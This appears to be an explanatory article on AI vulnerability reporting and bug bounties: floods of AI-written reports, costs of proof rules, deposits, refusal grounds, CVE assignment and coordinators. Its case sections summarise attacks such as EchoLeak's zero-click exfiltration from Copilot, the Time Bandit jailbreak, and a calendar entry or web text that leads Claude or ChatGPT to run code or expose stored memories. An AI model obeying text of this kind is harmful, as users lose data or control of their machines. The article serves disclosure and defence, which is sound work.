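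Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes stricter vetting and AI-based filters at the companies that run bounties. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) lists more changes at HackerOne, where report volume rose 22% in the third quarter of 2026 over the previous quarter. During that quarter, HackerOne began checking researchers' identities before they could submit, hired more triage staff, and let AI agents close obvious spam and duplicates. In October it gave customers more control over how many reports their public programs receive.

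Google first asked for more proof and later closed a reporting channel. In March 2026, the team behind its open-source bounty complained of reports with invented explanations of how to trigger a bug. The statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) requires higher-quality proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software. The article presents this as a broader ban on AI-generated submissions.

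Six months later, Google paused product vulnerability reports until at least early 2027, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). The program still accepts reports about its software supply chain, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026). Google's statement on the pause gives no figures from before and after March, so outsiders can't tell whether the proof rule failed or only slowed the growth in submissions.

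ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) explains that Google lowered its standard Chrome rewards because AI tools make it easy to write detailed reports of little value. Google now prefers concise reports with a clear proof of concept. SecurityWeek reports that the company expects to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, so it doesn't seem to be saving money.

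### Should a program ask whether AI wrote the report?

Stenberg added a question to curl's submission form that required reporters to declare any use of AI. He said it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. He also banned some reporters, but they could open a new account the next day.

He would now learn very little from an honest answer. In April he wrote that almost every report to curl involved AI to some degree and that most were very good. A program that rejected every report involving AI would have rejected most reports of real vulnerabilities.

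Anthropic's right to close AI-written reports that are false or theoretical is more useful than a rule that depends on reporters declaring their use of AI. Someone who uses AI to find and describe a bug can still earn a reward after validating it. Anthropic's older program, which paid no rewards, had the same rule.

Closing a report still takes some work. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three business days, and someone has to decide that a claim is false before the rule applies. The rule mostly saves the time maintainers could otherwise spend on long correspondence. Stenberg complained that in these exchanges they end up talking to "a proxy for a bot".

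### Evidence that anyone can invent

In May 2025, someone reported a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included a proof of concept, instructions for setting up the test and fake output from GDB, a debugger. Stenberg said he spent far too long on it before establishing that the function it named did not exist in curl.

A session log for Heron would be no harder to invent. A chatbot could write one in seconds, with plausible timestamped tool calls, and recording an edited web page takes only a little longer. Requiring such evidence still filters out people who won't make the effort, but there are fewer of them as the effort falls.

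Suppose 100 reports arrive, 10 of them valid, and 9 of the valid ones include a recording. If only 9 of the 90 false reports include one, half of the reports with recordings are valid. If recordings become easy to fake and 54 of the false reports include one, that share falls to one in seven. The recordings in the valid reports are as good as before, but a reviewer can no longer rely on a recording as a sign that a report is real.

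A rerun by the vendor is stronger proof because the reporter supplies only the input, and the vendor's own systems produce the output. To pass the test with a fake report, someone would have to write a rota that actually makes Heron leak a note, which would make the report true.

A rerun can still miss a rare failure, though, and it can reproduce a hallucination such as an invented list of server folders.

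A vendor can sometimes check a report faster by looking up the session than by rerunning it. The fake curl report named a function that Stenberg could have searched for in the source code before reading further. The vendor of a hosted assistant can search for the conversation ID in the same way, since an invented ID won't match any of its records. Recordings and logs are weak evidence if the vendor has no records to compare them with.

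### When does a proof rule pay?

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A vendor receives 100 reports, of which 10 are valid, and every report takes an hour to review. The vendor then requires every report to include the input file, a conversation ID and the results of twenty trials. This requirement deters 70 of the 90 false reports, but also 2 of the 10 valid ones.

Without the rule, reviewers spend 100 hours to find 10 valid reports. With it, they spend 28 hours to find 8. The rule saves 72 hours and loses two reports, so it pays only if a lost report is worth less than 36 hours of review. More generally, if each review takes *c* hours and the rule deters *F* false reports and *V* valid ones, it pays when a valid report is worth less than

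*c* × (1 + *F*/*V*)

hours of a reviewer's time. At an assumed cost of $100 an hour, 36 hours comes to $3,600. OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for a serious finding, so OpenAI presumably values such a report at more than that. A vendor that might lose two reports of hijacked mailboxes should probably read all 100. One that expects to lose two reports of odd wording should adopt the rule.

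That comparison assumes the vendor has 100 hours of staff time. If it has only 40 and reviews the reports in random order, it will find about 4 valid reports without the rule and all 8 that remain with it. In this model, the vendor finds more valid reports with the rule whenever it has fewer than 80 hours, even though the rule turns some valid reports away.

The result depends heavily on whom the rule deters:

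| Case | Reports left | Valid reports left | Valid reports found in 40 hours | A lost report must be worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 10 | 4 | – |
| Deters 70 false, 2 valid | 28 | 8 | 8 | 36 hours |
| Deters 70 false, 5 valid | 25 | 5 | 5 | 15 hours |
| Deters 20 false, 2 valid | 78 | 8 | 4.1 | 11 hours |

The last row represents a program whose false reporters have learned to fabricate the evidence. The program then gains almost nothing from the rule, even without counting the time spent checking the fabrications. If the extra files added half an hour to each review, the 78 reports would take 117 hours, more than the original 100 hours.

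Whether a strict rule is worthwhile also depends on the share of reports that are valid. Sophos, a security software company, has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions since late 2017, or 19%. That probably understates the share of true reports, because bounties don't usually pay for duplicates. If the rule deters the same proportions of valid and invalid reports as before, it is worthwhile when a valid report is worth less than about 75 hours if 5% of reports are valid, as at curl in 2025, but less than about 21 hours if 16% are, as at curl the following spring. A strict rule adopted when few reports are valid may therefore stop being justified when that share rises.

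The model's least realistic assumption is that every report takes an hour to review. If a reviewer can dismiss a false report in five minutes, reading all 100 takes only 17.5 hours, and the rule is worthwhile only when a lost report is valued at less than about four hours of review time. Strict proof rules make the most sense when false reports are convincing enough to take an hour to dismiss.

The model also leaves out the reporters' time. If all 28 remaining people ran the twenty trials, they would spend about 37 hours in total. The vendor doesn't pay for those hours unless the reward covers them.

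### Asking for proof in stages

A vendor could at first ask for only the claim, the prompt and a conversation ID. Staff would request the input file and repeated trials after confirming that the session existed.

Suppose that, in the model, this first check takes six minutes per report, removes 70 false reports and deters nobody with a valid one. Checking all 100 reports takes 10 hours, and reviewing the remaining 30 takes another 30 hours. The vendor finds all 10 valid reports in 40 hours, compared with 8 in 28 hours under the full rule, so each of the two extra reports adds six hours of work.

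A short form may attract more false reports. If their number doubled, the total would rise to 69 hours. Stages also cause delay, and by the time the vendor asks for the file, the accountant may have deleted it or Heron may run on a new model. The vendor can reduce that risk by preserving the session as soon as the first report arrives.

Software can do some of the early checks. According to Ng, HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, lets AI triage 70% of its submissions without human involvement and hopes to reach 85% by the end of 2026. It received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, so roughly 4,300 a month got no human decision. If the AI wrongly closed even 1% of those, about 43 valid reports would be lost each month. Software that triages reports about prompt injection should also be unable to act on the text it reads.

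### Trusting people with a record

Programs could let reporters with a good record send shorter reports, or could read their reports first. HackerOne already ranks researchers by the type of system they test, including AI models, and encourages companies to invite the best directly. The organisers of the DEF CON exercise also recommended a reputation system. Identity checks make such a system harder to cheat, because a banned reporter can't easily return under a new name.

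The accountant has no track record, though, and may never report anything again. A queue sorted by reputation would put her invoice near the bottom, below a routine finding from a well-known researcher. Identity checks could also deter someone who doesn't want an employer to know about the report. Only three of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI study allow anonymous reports. And a strong record in one field may not carry over to another, since a person who reliably finds memory errors may never have measured a success rate.

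### Making reporters pay a deposit

The developers of Firedancer, software that helps run the Solana cryptocurrency network, went further in October 2026. Ng reports that researchers must now destroy one SOL, the network's currency, for each report they want considered for a bounty. They don't get it back, even if their report is valid but someone else reported the same flaw first.

A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article proposed a milder version, in which the project would charge $10 for each report and pay $20 if it accepted the report. A reporter would gain $10 on each accepted report and lose $10 on each rejected one, so she would break even only if the project accepted half of her reports. At curl's confirmation rate in April 2026, the average reporter would lose about $7 per report. Larger rewards would change that result, but without them the fee would deter many people who have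 something real to report.

Deposits work especially badly for AI failures, because an honest reporter whose attack works only some of the time can lose her money by chance. The vendor could keep the deposit only if it finds that the evidence is fake, but then its staff would have to prove the fabrication. Even a refundable deposit would probably stop the accountant, who never wanted a reward, from reporting.

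### Letting the vendor set up the test

The most direct way to reduce work for both reporters and the program is to make success easy to verify. HackerOne recommends creating test accounts and access codes for reporters in advance. For safety problems, it suggests "flags", which are defined outcomes with a fixed payment. For example, a company might pay $250 for any prompt that produces an image containing blood.

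Planted strings could do the same for data leaks. If Heron's maker put a string in each test account and added a field for it to the report form, software could do the first check. Someone whose chatbot had invented a leak would have no string to enter. The vendor's staff would still need the input file to find the cause, but they would already know that something had leaked.

This takes money and maintenance that a small vendor may not be able to provide. HackerOne wants the test system to match the real one as closely as possible, so the vendor has to update both together. Otherwise, researchers will find bugs that don't affect its customers and miss ones that do. The vendor also has to foresee a harm before it can plant a string or define a flag for it. The accountant found her invoice in a real account that held no planted string, so she couldn't have reported it on a form that accepted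 only strings.

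## Why are some well-evidenced reports still refused?

A good report proves that a failure happened, but the vendor can still refuse it after deciding that the failure is not its responsibility. Vendors usually refuse on one of four grounds, shown here with Heron, the imaginary office assistant.

| Ground of refusal | How it might arise with Heron | What could change the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Not reproduced | The reviewer runs the test and sees no leak | Input file, conversation ID, log, success rate |
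| Reproduced, but no security impact | Heron shows the private note only to its owner | Proof that the text reached someone else, if it did |
| The user approved the action | The owner had turned off Heron's confirmation box | A leak with the box on, or a box that described a different action |
| Known or not fixable | Heron's maker is already rebuilding the comment feature | A leak that survives the rebuild |

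Recordings and logs can establish whether Heron leaked the note and help identify who received it, but not whether the owner took on the risk when she changed a setting or whether a planned fix already covers the problem.

### A report that Microsoft accepted

In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could use it to extract data from the Microsoft services connected to a user's account without the user clicking on anything. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and repaired it on its own servers in May, about four months later.

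Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, it scored 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard severity scale. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to install anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes that Microsoft also thanked Aim Labs publicly.

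None of the four grounds gave Microsoft much reason to refuse the EchoLeak report. The attacker was a stranger, the data belonged to the victim, and the victim had approved nothing. Microsoft might have called the technique known, since Willison (2025), a developer who writes about prompt injection, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. But Microsoft could close this route through Copilot without solving prompt injection in general.

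### Did the model leak a record or invent one?

In one case at OpenAI, the dispute was over whether any data had leaked. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report to OpenAI's Bugcrowd program claiming that ChatGPT had exposed other users' personal and health information. Uzonyi blames a "triage failure" for the way the program first handled the report. The program later reopened and validated it, rated it P1 (Bugcrowd's highest priority), and paid him $2,000.

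Bugcrowd's record lists the report as accepted and fixed. Uzonyi says OpenAI was still analysing the case after the fix and had not approved his material for publication. The rating and the payment support his claim that the flaw was real, but his explanation of the early refusal gives only his side.

He calls the underlying difficulty "hallucination–breach ambiguity". If a chatbot prints a name and a diagnosis, even an uncut video can't show whether the model took them from a stranger's session or made them up. The reporter could try to find the patient and ask, but that would further invade the patient's privacy.

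OpenAI is better placed to check, because it can search other customers' records for the same text. Rerunning the prompt may be less useful, since a leak between accounts could depend on what another customer was doing at that moment. A reporter who is told "not reproduced" could reasonably ask whether staff looked up the session or only repeated the prompt.

### A real failure outside the security rules

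In November 2024, David Kuszmar found a jailbreak of ChatGPT-4o that became known as Time Bandit. He contacted OpenAI, which referred him to Bugcrowd, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd didn't cover jailbreaks, so even a flawless recording of the jailbreak would not have brought the report into scope.

SC Media reports that Kuszmar went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. According to UZCERT's *ChatGPT-4o Vulnerability “Time Bandit”*, CERT/CC repeatedly reproduced the behaviour in its own tests. On 30 January 2025, CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* as VU#733789. Cullen, who wrote the note, quotes OpenAI as thanking the reporter and saying that it constantly works to make its models more robust against jailbreaks.

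Kuszmar got that acknowledgement two to three months after his discovery by going through CERT/CC, which accepted a jailbreak as a vulnerability when OpenAI's bounty program did not.

More evidence can overturn a "no security impact" ruling only when the impact exists and the reporter failed to show it. For the Heron leak, a screenshot from the attacker's account would be enough. If a jailbreak's only result is text on the reporter's own screen, more evidence would not change the ruling because there is no security impact to show.

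### When the user has agreed

On 9 February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, packages that connect Anthropic's Claude to programs on a user's computer. If a user vaguely asked Claude to take care of the events in a calendar, an entry written by an attacker could lead Claude to run code on the user's machine.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* includes the user's request, the calendar entry and pictures of the result. LayerX calls the attack reliable but doesn't give the number of trials. It rated the flaw 10 out of 10 and said it affects 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users.

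Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic's reason was that users choose which extensions to install and what to let them do. A spokesperson added that the attack works only on someone who has deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and that the tools require care, as any third-party software does.

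Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, replied that people have to give these tools deep access to get any benefit from them, and that AI companies then disclaim responsibility for the outcome. He wants a "shared responsibility" model that states who must secure each layer.

Anthropic did not deny in these statements that the code ran, so a longer video or a complete list of tool calls would have added nothing. Even LayerX's point that no confirmation box appeared fits Anthropic's account, because the user had switched the boxes off.

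LayerX and Anthropic disagree about how far the user's permission extends. LayerX argues that data from a calendar should never pass to a program that can run code unless the user has explicitly agreed at least once. Anthropic's view is that the user agreed by installing the program and letting it run unprompted. That seems right about commands the user wanted, but it is less convincing about commands from a stranger, because letting a program run unprompted doesn't mean agreeing to let strangers direct it.

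LayerX's figures are open to question too. The 10,000 users are people with the extensions, and LayerX doesn't estimate how many of them had a calendar connector, a connector that runs code, and prompts turned off. LayerX also set the severity score itself. A test with the prompts on would have been more useful than either number, because if the code had still run, Anthropic could no longer have relied on the user's permission.

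Anthropic has accepted at least one report about these extensions. Koi Security, another security company, found that three of Anthropic's own extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, were open to prompt injection. It reported the flaws through HackerOne on 3 July 2025, and Anthropic rated them high severity, at 8.9, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*. Much as in the attack LayerX described, an attacker's text could cause code to run on the user's computer.

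The two failures had different causes. Koi had found a mistake in Anthropic's code, which passed outside text into commands without neutralizing it first. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop Extensions enabling remote code execution* explains that version 0.1.9 of the extensions corrected this. In LayerX's case, each program worked as designed, and the harm came from Claude's decision to combine them. A report is much harder to refuse when it traces the failure to a specific error in the vendor's code.

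A company may refuse a well-evidenced report because the user approved the action that led to the harm. The clearest published example is Anthropic's rule that users who turn on Claude Code's auto-accept-edits mode are responsible if other software executes an edited file. Even if a reporter submits a complete log of the edit, the execution and the resulting damage, Anthropic will not treat it as a vulnerability in Claude Code, because this is exactly the case the rule describes.

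The reporter can at least read that rule before she starts. If a vendor cites its "threat model" only in its reply, she learns of it after doing the work. Anthropic may also, at its discretion, pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. That would be a modest but sensible outcome when a finding is real and surprising to users but the vendor considers the behavior intended.

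### Known problems and problems with no patch

Anthropic will probably treat new bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt as known problems while it works on a broader fix. It also pays only one bounty when several vulnerabilities share an underlying cause. These rules make sense if the broader fix works, because it would then cover many bypasses.

When a vendor refuses a report because the finding was already known, the reporter can't check whether that is true. At a July 2026 online forum on AI and vulnerability reports, held by the program that runs the CVE catalogue, Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom described organizations that find a vulnerability internally and receive the same finding from outside months later (CVE Program, 2026). An honest vendor in that position would give the same answer as one that wants to avoid paying. The vendor could remove most of the doubt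 by telling the reporter when it opened its own record of the problem.

A reporter whose finding is refused as a duplicate can keep the original input and run it again after the repair. If the bypass still works, she has evidence that her finding was separate. This takes patience, since nobody outside the company knows when a broad repair will be finished.

Refusals made because nothing can be fixed are harder to document, since vendors seldom give that reason. LayerX suspects it was why Anthropic refused its report. It argues that companies resist when a fix would require restricting what the model is allowed to do on its own, rather than correcting one faulty component. Anthropic gave a different reason, so this remains LayerX's interpretation.

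A flaw can stay open even after the vendor accepts the report. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, by the security company Tenable, describes a way for text on a website to expose what ChatGPT had stored about a user, and lists the flaw as unpatched. OpenAI has one model search the web and keeps the user's memories from it, presumably to prevent this sort of attack. Fixing a flawed separation like this can take longer than a reporter is willing to wait.

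### Published cases over-represent disputes

People whose reports are refused have more reason to publish than people whose reports are accepted, because they have a grievance and often a warning for users. An accepted report may leave little to publish, and the vendor may not allow publication. Security companies also gain attention from a dramatic finding, whether or not the vendor agrees with it.

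The cases in this section can't be used to calculate a refusal rate, because refused reports are probably more likely to become public than accepted ones. Suppose a vendor receives 100 well-evidenced reports and accepts 90. If one in ten of the accepted reports and eight in ten of the refused ones become public, readers will see nine acceptances and eight refusals. The vendor will seem to refuse almost half of all well-evidenced reports when it refuses a tenth.

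Disputes also appear in research that doesn't depend on famous cases. Piao and colleagues summarize earlier studies in which bug hunters consistently complain of slow responses, limited feedback and disagreements over severity, complaints that predate most AI products.

### When the model belongs to another company

Suppose Heron runs on a model from a second company. Heron's maker can see the documents, the system prompt and the tool calls, so it is better placed to reproduce the leak. The model's developer can then try the same text and file outside Heron. If the model follows the hidden instruction there too, the weakness is at least partly in the model. If it doesn't, the cause may be the way Heron presents documents to the model, or the developer may have tested under different conditions.

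Either company could reduce the danger. The developer could train the model to ignore such instructions, and Heron's maker could require confirmation before Heron posts private text. Each can therefore say that the other should fix the problem. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between vulnerability disclosure and AI security, lists ownership of a vulnerability as an unresolved problem. It argues that attempts to adapt existing processes to AI security reports are "doomed to fail", which seems too strong given that Microsoft handled EchoLeak through an ordinary process. But Microsoft sold and ran the whole product affected by EchoLeak, so nobody had to settle who owned the flaw.

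The same uncertainty affects rewards. Anthropic may, at its discretion, pay $100 when it coordinates a report and a third party fixes the flaw. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in the connection between two companies' products may therefore earn much less than for a similar flaw inside one of them.

Some flaws affect many vendors. Piao and colleagues report that Boucher and colleagues told the makers of several commercial language systems about a weakness the systems shared. They received little response, and most of the companies did not fix it at the time. AI researchers have repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to send findings of this kind, and often had to file a separate report with each developer. Eight of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey coordinate with other organizations in some way.

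### Who assigns a CVE identifier?

A reporter can't simply give a flaw a CVE number. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign them under the program's rules, and official disclosure guidance suggests that organizations consider becoming CNAs if they expect regular reports, as CPO Magazine notes. Microsoft itself supplied the record for EchoLeak. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* classifies the flaw as a form of injection and carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which means the affected software runs only on the vendor's servers. Customers had no patch to install, but the number gave everyone a common name for the flaw.

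If a public flaw falls outside the scope of every ordinary authority, the decision passes to a CNA of last resort. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that these bodies may have to decide on incomplete technical information. They rely on suppliers to confirm a finding, and an overloaded supplier may not answer in time, which can delay the identifier as well as the repair. If the responsible owner turns up later, the record may have to be transferred.

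Someone also has to decide how many identifiers a flaw needs. Under the CVE rules, vulnerabilities get separate identifiers only if they can be fixed independently. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) applies this rule to machine learning and concludes that two versions of the same algorithm should get separate identifiers only if their fixes are independent. For ten assistants that share one hosted model, the rule would give one identifier if the developer could fix the model for all of them, and as many as ten if each assistant needed its own fix, such as a confirmation box.

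The paper describes this test as "slippery" for machine learning. Developers may not know whether two jailbreaks can be fixed independently until they have retrained the model and tried both again. A flaw may therefore be real even if it has no CVE number. Ray Carney of Tenable pointed out at the forum that a flaw with a number isn't necessarily urgent.

### What a coordinator can do

CERT/CC can test a reported flaw, find the companies it affects and publish their replies in one place. It did this in April 2025 for two jailbreaks that worked on a number of generative AI services (CERT/CC, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, 2025). The note has its own number, VU#667211, so a flaw can have a public identifier even without a CVE number. The note also includes a statement from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which promised to keep improving its model's protections.

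The group had prepared for such cases. Its parent institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023, and two of the institute's staff presented the first lessons at a security conference the following year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). Some of the lessons date from 2014 and 2015, when CERT/CC studied why vulnerabilities in internet-connected devices were hard to find, analyse and repair. *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* explains that CERT/CC later recognized many of the same difficulties in AI systems. The overlap gives some support to people who would rather extend the existing process than build a new one.

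A coordinator can't make a vendor fix a flaw or pay a bounty. It helps most when a vendor hasn't answered, when the vendor's own channel excludes the flaw, or when several companies need to be told about it at the same time. In a case like LayerX's, the coordinator could publish both positions, but the vendor would still decide what its users had agreed to.

Many AI researchers don't know that they can ask coordinators such as CERT/CC for help. Longpre and colleagues found that they were less aware of these coordinators than software security experts were. That matters because, as Carnegie Mellon University warns, a flaw in one model may be present in dozens of products built on the same technology.

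The reporter should check the bounty's rules before she contacts a coordinator. Anthropic's rules, for example, forbid telling third parties about a vulnerability and make no exception for CERT/CC. If she expects a finding to affect several vendors, involving the coordinator from the start may be simpler.
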